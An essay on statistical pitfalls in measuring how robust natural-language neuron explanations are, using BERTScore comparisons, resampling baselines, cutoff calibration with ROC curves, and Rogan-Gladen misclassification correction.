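Three people described each neuron in MILAN's training data, using the same 15 images and masks. They were asked to summarize everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence, and were told that the regions might show several different things. They took about 30 seconds per neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports the agreement between their descriptions as an average BERTScore for each of seven networks. The averages range from 0.17 to 0.27.

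For some neurons, the three descriptions are close to rewordings, such as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another neuron, people wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could fairly summarize the same pictures, because chains, poles and snakes are all long and thin. Some people named the objects and others named the shape, as with "fencing" and "vertical lines".

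The table compares this agreement with the scores of two automatic methods, measured against the human descriptions. In each row, MILAN was trained only on the other networks.

| Network | Two people | MILAN and people | Network Dissection and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
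| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Network Dissection can only answer with a word from its list, yet it agrees with people about as well as a second person does. MILAN agrees with them better than they agree with one another. That doesn't make its descriptions better than human ones, because short, common phrases tend to be fairly close to everybody's wording. (The scoring may also have helped. BERTScore can compare a text with several references and keep the best match, and each neuron had three.)

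Hernandez and colleagues also ran 13 tests of how well MILAN describes neurons it wasn't trained on. Its agreement with people ranged from 0.27, when it was trained on image generators and tested on classifiers, to 0.52, when it was trained and tested on different neurons of a single image generator.

All these averages are below 0.642. By the 2023 study's rule, the average pair of human descriptions would count as a changed explanation, even though the neuron and the images were the same.

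This comparison only works if both papers used the same BERTScore settings, and neither states them. Different settings can change the scores a lot. Bai and colleagues scored human descriptions from the same dataset, for 103 neurons of the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, and got an average agreement of 0.848, compared with 0.21 in the MILAN paper. Rescaling explains only part of the gap. With the default model's baseline of about 0.831, 0.848 becomes 0.10, but it should if anything be higher than 0.21, because Bai and colleagues kept only neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. The papers may have used different embedding models or averaged the pairs differently. The comparison with 0.642 is only suggestive until someone scores both sets of descriptions with the same code.

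There is also a good objection to using human agreement as a reference at all. MILAN is one trained model, not a group of people, and it always outputs its highest-scoring phrase, so it should return the same phrase whenever it gets the same images. Its wording also has much less room to vary. In the 13 tests, its more than 50,000 descriptions contain about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions contain about 4,600.

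The reply is right about MILAN's own variation. Under the weakest random noise in the 2023 study, MILAN's old and new descriptions averaged 0.886, so they were probably much more alike than two people's descriptions are. Human agreement still helps in judging a low score. "Vertical lines" and "fencing" scored 0.327, which is higher than the average for two people describing the same pictures, if both scores used the same settings. A score that low could therefore come from two reasonable descriptions of one neuron.

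### Running the method again on other images

To measure MILAN's own variation, a researcher has to run it on two separate samples of the same kind of undisturbed images. The samples must differ because running MILAN twice on the same images would produce identical descriptions. Comparing the two sets of descriptions shows how much an explanation depends on which images the researcher happened to collect. A robustness claim should use this variation as its baseline. If faint noise changes no more explanations than a fresh sample does, the noise isn't a special weakness of the method.

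The closest published work is the stability experiment by Yan and colleagues, who ran Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on 100 bootstrap samples of one probing dataset. Each sample had as many images as the original dataset, drawn at random with replacement, so some images appeared several times and about 37% didn't appear.

The middle columns below give their results, averaged over neurons. The last column uses the first of these to give limits on the probability that two runs agree. If a neuron's most common label has a share p of the runs, this probability is between p² and p. The same limits hold for the average over neurons, with the average share in place of p.

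| Network | Method | Runs giving the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs | Neurons whose label differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 | 21–37% |
| ResNet50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 | 33–55% |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 | 9–17% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 | 49–74% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 | 72–92% |
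| ConvNeXt-base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 | 46–71% |

Network Dissection was the more stable method on two of the networks but by far the less stable one on ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional design. On that network, at least 72% of the neurons would get a different label from one sample to the next, even if the images were not disturbed. If a study disturbed the images and found that 80% of labels changed, that would be at most 8 percentage points more than would have changed anyway.

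Designed perturbations changed 85% to 99% of Network Dissection's labels in ResNet50's deeper layers, far more than the 21% to 37% expected from resampling. This gap supports the 2023 study's strongest evidence. The random-noise results are less alarming, because Gaussian noise changed at most 17.6% of the labels in VGG16's last layer, which is below the resampling range for ResNet50. Comparing two different networks is only a rough check, but faint noise may well matter less than the choice of images.

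Yan and colleagues also propose replacing the single label with a set of labels that comes with a guarantee. Their method adds labels in order of frequency until the set S covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The guarantee assumes that the best label, c*, is on the candidate list and that its true similarity to the neuron beats every other label's by at least a margin Δ. Then

P(c* ∈ S) ≥ Σᵢ C(K, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(K − i), for i from 0 to K − k − 1

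K is the number of runs, k is the number whose label is in S, and p is now a limit on the chance that a single run gives a wrong label. With K = 100 and k = 95, the right-hand side is the probability of at most four wrong runs, which is 0.997 if p is 1% and 0.44 if p is 5%.

The size of p depends heavily on the margin. For the simplest similarity measure, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, the formulas give

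p = 2 · |C| · exp(−nΔ² / 2)

with |C| candidate labels and n images. For about 1,200 labels and the 63,296 images in Network Dissection's collection, a margin of 0.02 gives a p of 0.8%. A margin of 0.01 gives a p of about 100, and a limit of 100 on a probability guarantees nothing. So the guarantee is strong when one label is clearly ahead and empty for close rivals like "cat" at 0.11 and "leg" at 0.10, where a label is most likely to flip.

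The formula also treats the 100 runs as independent, although all the samples come from one collection. If that collection contains few pictures of cats without visible legs, nearly every sample will have the same gap, and the runs can produce the same wrong label. Resampling therefore probably understates how much the results would vary with a newly collected dataset.

There seems to be no published rerun of this kind for free-text descriptions, but it wouldn't be difficult to do. A researcher could split the 36,500 images that MILAN used for VGG16 into two random halves, describe every neuron from each half, and score the pairs with F1-BERT. The halves share no images, so each neuron would get two different sets of 15 top images. The network would have to process each image only once, because its activations can be reused. With CLIP-Dissect, this reuse kept the extra running time for 100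 samples to about 30%.

Exact matching would be too crude for comparing explanations. Yan and colleagues show one neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the probing dataset grew from 100 to 10,000 images. Exact matching would count these labels as unrelated, though all three would suit pictures of shop signs.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much free-text descriptions of the same neuron vary. Describe-and-Dissect captions each of a neuron's top images and has a language model summarize the captions. Bai and colleagues replaced the captioning model, BLIP, with its successor, BLIP-2, and compared the old and new descriptions of 200 undisturbed neurons. The average BERTScore was 0.887, which they take as evidence that the two versions find similar concepts. If that is a raw score from the default model, it corresponds to a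 rescaled score of only 0.33. A robustness study with a cutoff of 0.642 on rescaled scores would then count the average pair as changed.

Some of those differences were real, because BLIP-2 missed simple features such as colours or textures for a few neurons. A new captioning model is also a bigger change than a new sample of images. Even so, descriptions that the method's developers considered similar normally got low rescaled scores.

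Describe-and-Dissect's explanations can also vary when nothing has changed, because its language model words its summaries differently from run to run. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues found that 59% of the neurons in the fourth layer of a satellite-image network had labels that resembled no other neuron's. In another experiment, the figure was 51%. With a method like this, a researcher should also repeat the run on identical images to separate the effect of the images from the randomness of the wording.

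### Random pairs of labels

BERTScore's standard baseline comes from random web sentences, but a robustness study needs a baseline from pairs of unrelated neuron explanations. The best source is the explanation method's own output. VGG16's last layer has 512 neurons, so its descriptions form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. Scoring a few thousand random pairs takes little effort and needs no human judgement.

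The pairs have to come from the same method because stock phrases like MILAN's "colored objects" raise the score of unrelated descriptions. Adjectives are also twice as common in MILAN's descriptions as in people's, so human descriptions of unrelated neurons would probably share fewer words.

Random pairs aren't always unrelated, though, because several neurons in a layer can respond to the same thing. Bai and colleagues found that 41.65% of the neurons in one layer of a land-cover classifier had labels about fishing. In about 17% of random pairs from such a layer (0.4165²), both labels would be about fishing. A researcher should at least report the average with and without pairs that have identical labels, and could also leave out pairs of neurons that share many top images.

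Bai and colleagues computed the scores needed for such a baseline but didn't report their average. They took 500 random pairs of output neurons from a ResNet50 and measured the CLIP cosine between the two labels in each pair. They wanted to know whether neurons with similar images get similar labels, so they reported only the correlation between image similarity and label similarity, which was 0.44.

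MILAN's average F1-BERT under designed perturbations is just over 0.4, which may be roughly what unrelated MILAN phrases score, though this average is the only hint. If so, "vertical lines" and "fencing", at 0.327, score lower than two random MILAN phrases typically would.

With both references in hand, a researcher can place any score F between them:

position = (F − U) / (S − U)

U is the average for unrelated neurons and S the average for undisturbed neurons on fresh images. A position of 0 means "as different as two random explanations", and 1 means "as similar as two runs without a disturbance". Take F = 0.6 again. With U = 0.10 and S = 0.65, the position is 0.91, and the pair looks like ordinary variation. With U = 0.40 and S = 0.90, the position is 0.40, and the pair is closer to unrelated. (These values of U and S are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.)

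### The same label for every neuron

A method that gives every neuron the same label explains nothing, so it is a useful check on any score meant to measure quality. Bai and colleagues tried this with the word "depictions", comparing it and the labels from three real methods with the human descriptions of the 103 ResNet152 neurons. The table gives the averages over all four layers.

| Source of the label | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
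|---|---|---|---|
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.7864 | 0.2496 | 0.8541 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7766 | 0.1089 | 0.8489 |
| MILAN | 0.7698 | 0.1391 | 0.8472 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7390 | 0.1970 | 0.8368 |
| Another person | 0.7884 | 0.1215 | 0.8482 |

"Depictions" scores higher than all three methods on all three scores, except in the last layer, where Describe-and-Dissect is ahead by 0.0064 on BERTScore and slightly ahead on the CLIP cosine. By BERTScore and mpnet, "Depictions" even matches people's descriptions better than another person's description does.

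Bai and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among the people describing a neuron. If three people describe it as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", a vague label that is moderately close to all three can have a higher average similarity than a specific label that matches one well but misses the others.

The toy model of a cone of embeddings shows that this can happen with any cosine. Suppose a component common to all the descriptions accounts for a fraction s of each one's squared length, and their remaining components are at right angles to one another. The cosine between two people's descriptions is then s, while the cosine between a person's description and an empty label, containing only the common component, is √s. Since √s is larger than s for any s between 0 and 1, the empty label always scores higher. For mpnet, people's descriptions have an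 average cosine of 0.12, so an ideal empty label could reach about √0.12 ≈ 0.35, compared with the 0.25 that "Depictions" reached.

Bai and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these human descriptions as the correct answers when comparing methods. In a robustness study, a method that always answers "depictions" would also look perfectly robust, because its F1-BERT would be 1 under every disturbance. Vaguer descriptions can improve both results, so a robustness score needs a separate test of whether the labels fit their neurons.

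The constant label also helps judge small differences between methods. On the 13 tests from the MILAN paper, *DeViL* reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for the image-captioning model ClipCap, and 0.382 for its own model. It acknowledges that the margins are small but argues that such differences can still indicate a reliable ranking.

The results of the individual tests support that argument for one of the two comparisons. DeViL's model scored higher than MILAN in 11 of the 13 tests, so its lead of 0.02 is at least consistent. Against ClipCap, it was ahead in five tests, behind in four and level in four, which is no ranking at all. (BLEU separated these two more clearly, at 6.28 for DeViL's model and 3.99 for ClipCap.)

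Even DeViL's consistent lead over MILAN is hard to interpret. In the test by Bai and colleagues, the label "depictions", which does not depend on the neuron, beat MILAN by 0.0069. That is about 0.04 after rescaling with the default model's baseline, or twice DeViL's lead.

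## Choosing a cutoff and correcting the count

Any F1-BERT cutoff will misclassify some pairs of explanations. A researcher can estimate how often by calibrating the score against human verdicts on a sample of pairs, and can then use the error rates to correct the count of changed explanations.

An uncalibrated cutoff can perform very badly. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used BERTScore to decide whether five question-answering systems had answered correctly. They set the cutoff at 0.5 because it seemed "the most natural choice". On about 3,000 questions from one collection, BERTScore's judgments matched human judgments 67.5% to 76.0% of the time, depending on the system, while a second person's matched at least 95.5% of the time. For three of the five systems, calling every answer correct would have been more accurate than using BERTScore.

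### Collecting human verdicts

The researcher has to write down which sense of "the same explanation" the study uses before anyone judges a pair. People can judge whether two phrases mean the same thing from the phrases alone, but they also need the neuron's images to judge whether the phrases pick out the same regions.

The pairs should come from every explanation method, layer and disturbance level in the study. Explanations of neurons in deeper layers tend to mention more objects, while those for shallower layers mention more colours and textures, and BERTScore may handle these differently. The sample should also include pairs from undisturbed reruns, since the study will need to count changes there too.

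Several people should judge each pair without knowing its score, its method or how strong the disturbance was. The study should then report how often they agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when most pairs are unchanged, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges agree on 90% of pairs and each calls 80% of them unchanged. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 ≈ 0.69. Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.86 to 1.00 for judging answers to factual questions. Kappas would probably be lower for judging loose phrases like MILAN's. If the judges often disagree, no cutoff can match them all.

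### The ROC curve

Call a pair unchanged if the two explanations are identical or one is a paraphrase of the other. Each possible cutoff then has two rates:

- the detection rate D, the share of substantive changes that score at or below the cutoff
- the false-alarm rate A, the share of unchanged pairs that score at or below it

(Medical statisticians call D the sensitivity of a test and 1 − A its specificity.)

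Raising the cutoff from the lowest score to the highest raises both rates from 0 to 1. Plotting D against A at each cutoff gives the ROC curve. A perfect score has a cutoff where D is 1 and A is 0. The curve for a useless score stays near the diagonal, where D equals A.

The pairs Srivastava and colleagues published are enough for a toy version. Excluding the six open pairs, seven are substantive changes and two are near-paraphrases.

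| Cutoff | Changes detected | Paraphrases counted as changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.642 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.659 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.858 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.942 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

The area under this curve is 13/14, or 0.93, because 13 of the 14 comparisons between a change and a paraphrase are in the right order. Nine pairs are too few to judge how good F1-BERT is, but they are enough to show a problem that recalibration can't fix. No cutoff detects all seven changes without a false alarm, because "doors" and "wall" scored higher than a near-paraphrase. Moving the cutoff only selects a different point on the curve, and rescaling doesn't change the curve. Improving the curve requires a different score or information that F1-BERT doesn't use, such as the images.

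The researcher should choose the cutoff on one half of the judged pairs and measure D and A on the other half, because a cutoff usually looks better on the pairs used to choose it than on new ones. All the pairs from one neuron should go into the same half. A neuron's explanation may change from "doors" to "wall" at three noise levels, for example, and those three pairs amount to one test.

A study that wants its count of changes to be hard to dispute could choose a cutoff on the curve that holds the false-alarm rate to, say, 5%, and accept more missed changes. If the researcher plans to correct the count afterwards, a cutoff that makes D − A large is better, as the correction formula shows.

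### Why equal errors don't give the right count

The cutoff of 0.642 balances false alarms against missed changes, so the total is right for the 500 pairs used to set it, but not necessarily for other pairs.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 200 of the 500 pairs had really changed, and the cutoff produced 40 errors of each kind.

| | At or below the cutoff | Above the cutoff | Total |
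|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unchanged | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The detection rate is 160/200 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 40/300 ≈ 0.133. The score counts 200 pairs as changed, which is correct. Now apply the same cutoff to a layer where the true rate of change is t. The observed rate p consists of the changes it detects plus the false alarms:

p = D · t + A · (1 − t)

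If 5% of the explanations have changed, the measured rate is p = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.133 × 0.95 ≈ 0.167, or 16.7%. If 80% have changed, it is p = 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.133 × 0.20 ≈ 0.667, or 66.7%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the direction of this bias for language models that grade answers as right or wrong. In the notation used here, the observed rate is correct only when the true rate is A/(A + 1 − D). The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. In the example, the point is 0.133/0.333 = 40%, which equals the share of changed pairs in the calibration sample.

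A robustness study compares disturbances of different strengths, so the true rate of changed explanations should vary between them. If the error rates stay fixed, an equal-error cutoff would exaggerate the effect of faint noise and understate the effect of strong noise. This bias could partly explain why MILAN's published rates climb so slowly as the noise gets stronger.

At low true rates, most of the neurons on the "changed" list are also there by mistake. The share of flagged pairs that have really changed is D · t / p, a formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests. At a true rate of 5%, this share is 0.04/0.167 = 24%, so about three in four flagged neurons would have kept their explanation, and correcting the total doesn't identify them.

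### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the equation for the observed rate and solves it for the true one:

p = A + (D − A) · t

t = (p − A) / (D − A)

For the layer that read as 16.7%,

t = (0.167 − 0.133) / (0.80 − 0.133) = 0.033 / 0.667 = 0.05

which recovers the true 5%. Researchers have recently taken up this formula to correct the verdicts of language-model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists it in the same form. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and corrected its verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots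 they tried.

We can also use the equation to compare two explanation methods. If they have the same D and A, the false alarms cancel when we subtract one observed rate from the other, leaving the true difference multiplied by D − A. In the example D − A is 0.667, so differences between methods shrink by a third. True rates of 5% and 35% would be observed as 16.7% and 36.7%, a gap of 20 points instead of 30.

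But error rates can differ between methods. Suppose two methods both have a true rate of 20% and a detection rate of 0.80, but the false-alarm rate is 0.133 for one and 0.05 for the other because its phrasing varies less. The observed rates are then 26.7% and 20%, a gap of almost 7 points between equally robust methods.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both sides with the same error rates can make such a comparison worse. In one test, the language model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind in a judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after the shared correction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers (D − A was about 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). A study that compares MILAN with another free-text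 method should therefore have people judge pairs from both and estimate separate error rates for each method.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

D and A come from a limited number of judged pairs, so they have sampling errors of their own. In the example their standard errors are

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028 for the detection rate

√(0.133 × 0.867 / 300) ≈ 0.020 for the false-alarm rate

That gives 95% intervals of about 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.09 to 0.17. For the corrected rate, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

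Var(t) = [p(1 − p)/n + t² · D(1 − D)/m₁ + (1 − t)² · A(1 − A)/m₀] / (D − A)²

where n is the number of neurons in the study, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of changed and unchanged pairs used to estimate D and A. With 512 neurons, as in VGG16's last layer, the corrected rate of 5% has a standard error of 3.7 points. Its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 12%, so the data are compatible with no changes at all. The uncorrected rate of 16.7% would come with a much narrower interval of roughly 13% to 20%, which doesn't contain the true value.

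Even with unlimited neurons, the standard error in this example would stay at 2.8 points because of the uncertainty in A. When changes are rare, judging more unchanged pairs helps more than judging more changed ones. A rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives about four unchanged pairs for every changed one here. D − A is squared in the denominator, so the corrected rate is almost useless if the score barely separates changes from paraphrases.

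Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

The simplest intervals are often too narrow. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) simulated almost a million data sets and found that the traditional intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should. Bayesian intervals and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel did well. Lee and colleagues also use the Lang-Reiczigel method. For the 5% example, its interval is again about 0% to 12%.

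The correction requires people to judge pairs, and for a single layer and noise level it is often better to use their judgments directly. Judging 100 random pairs from the layer with the 5% rate, and ignoring F1-BERT, would give a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 from the correction with 500 judged pairs. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven language-model judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on using human verdicts directly. The correction is worthwhile when one set of error rates can be used for many conditions. Srivastava and colleagues report random-noise results for MILAN in 75 combinations of layer, noise type and noise level, and dividing 500 judged pairs among them would leave fewer than seven for each.

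Prediction-powered inference is a compromise. People judge a random sample of the pairs from one condition, and the researcher subtracts the amount by which the score's rate exceeds theirs on that sample from the score's rate for the whole condition. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided that the judged pairs are a random part of the same data. Lee and colleagues point out that it is biased if the judged pairs have a different true rate from the condition being measured. For example, an equal-error cutoff makes the excess in the calibration sample zero by design, so the method would subtract nothing and leave the 16.7% unchanged.

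### Identical pairs

Error rates from one condition can be reused in another only if they stay the same, and for neuron explanations the false-alarm rate won't. Two identical descriptions score 1, so they can never be a false alarm. Faint noise leaves many descriptions word for word the same, and stronger noise leaves fewer. The false-alarm rate among pairs whose meaning hasn't changed therefore rises with the noise, even if BERTScore rates paraphrases the same way as before.

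When a fifth of the images carried the faintest noise, 6.45% of MILAN's descriptions in the last layer counted as changed. If the score is better than chance, its false-alarm rate in that condition can't be higher than about 6.45%. But the limit may be this low only because most descriptions in that condition were identical, so the false-alarm rate could be higher where there was more rewording. Applying the limit to the condition where 28.7% of descriptions counted as changed would imply that at least 24% really changed, and that minimum may be too high.

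The solution is to calibrate only on pairs that are not identical. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 300 unchanged calibration pairs were identical. All 40 false alarms then came from the other 100, so the false-alarm rate among reworded pairs is 0.40, three times the earlier figure. Now suppose there are 1,000 neurons under faint noise, with the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate among reworded pairs.

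| | Calibration pairs | Neurons under faint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 200 | 50 |
| Reworded but unchanged | 100 | 95 |
| Identical | 200 | 855 |
| Counted as changed by the score | 160 + 40 = 200 | 40 + 38 = 78 |

Correcting the observed rate of 7.8% with the false-alarm rate for all unchanged pairs gives (0.078 − 0.133)/0.667, or about −8%, which is impossible. Flor and colleagues note that researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which here would hide 50 real changes. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result as a sign that the error rates may not fit the data.

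Without the identical pairs, 78 of the remaining 145 count as changed, or 53.8%. Then

t = (0.538 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) ≈ 0.345

and 0.345 × 145 = 50 neurons, which is the true number. As a share of all 1,000 neurons that is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%.

The error rates and the observed rate have to refer to the same kind of unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) mixes units in its correction for a language-model judge that looked for defects in conversations with automated agents. The judge's detection rate of about 0.2 was for patterns of defects, while the rate to be corrected was for single turns of a conversation. The paper therefore presents its result, that an observed 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, only as an order of magnitude. Applying a false-alarm rate for all unchanged pairs to a count that leaves out identical pairs would cause the same kind of error.

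Error rates may still vary after identical pairs are set aside. Strong disturbances may push descriptions further from the original, making changes easier to detect, while faint ones may mostly produce near misses like "doors" and "wall". Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups that a judge may treat differently, such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. For neuron explanations, sensible groups would be faint and strong disturbances, or pairs that share a word and pairs that don't. Each group needs enough judged pairs, so a few broad groups will usually work better than many narrow ones.

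### What a robustness study should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for language-model judges, and much of it carries over to text scores, including the advice to weaken the claim when the error rates look bad. A study that counts changed explanations with F1-BERT or a similar score should report:

- **The score's settings.** For BERTScore, this means the one-line settings code that the package prints, along with the cutoff.
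- **The human verdicts.** Readers need the definition of "the same explanation", the number of judges and their agreement, and where the pairs came from.
- **The error rates.** D and A should come from pairs that played no part in choosing the cutoff, with intervals, and separately for each explanation method. The number of identical pairs belongs here too.
- **The observed and corrected rates.** The corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in D and A.
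- **The rerun baseline.** This is the corrected rate of change between two undisturbed samples of images, for comparison with the corrected rate under the disturbance.
- **Sample pairs from both sides of the cutoff.** A random selection is best, with the scores and the neurons' top images, so that readers can decide for themselves about pairs like "vertical lines" and "fencing".
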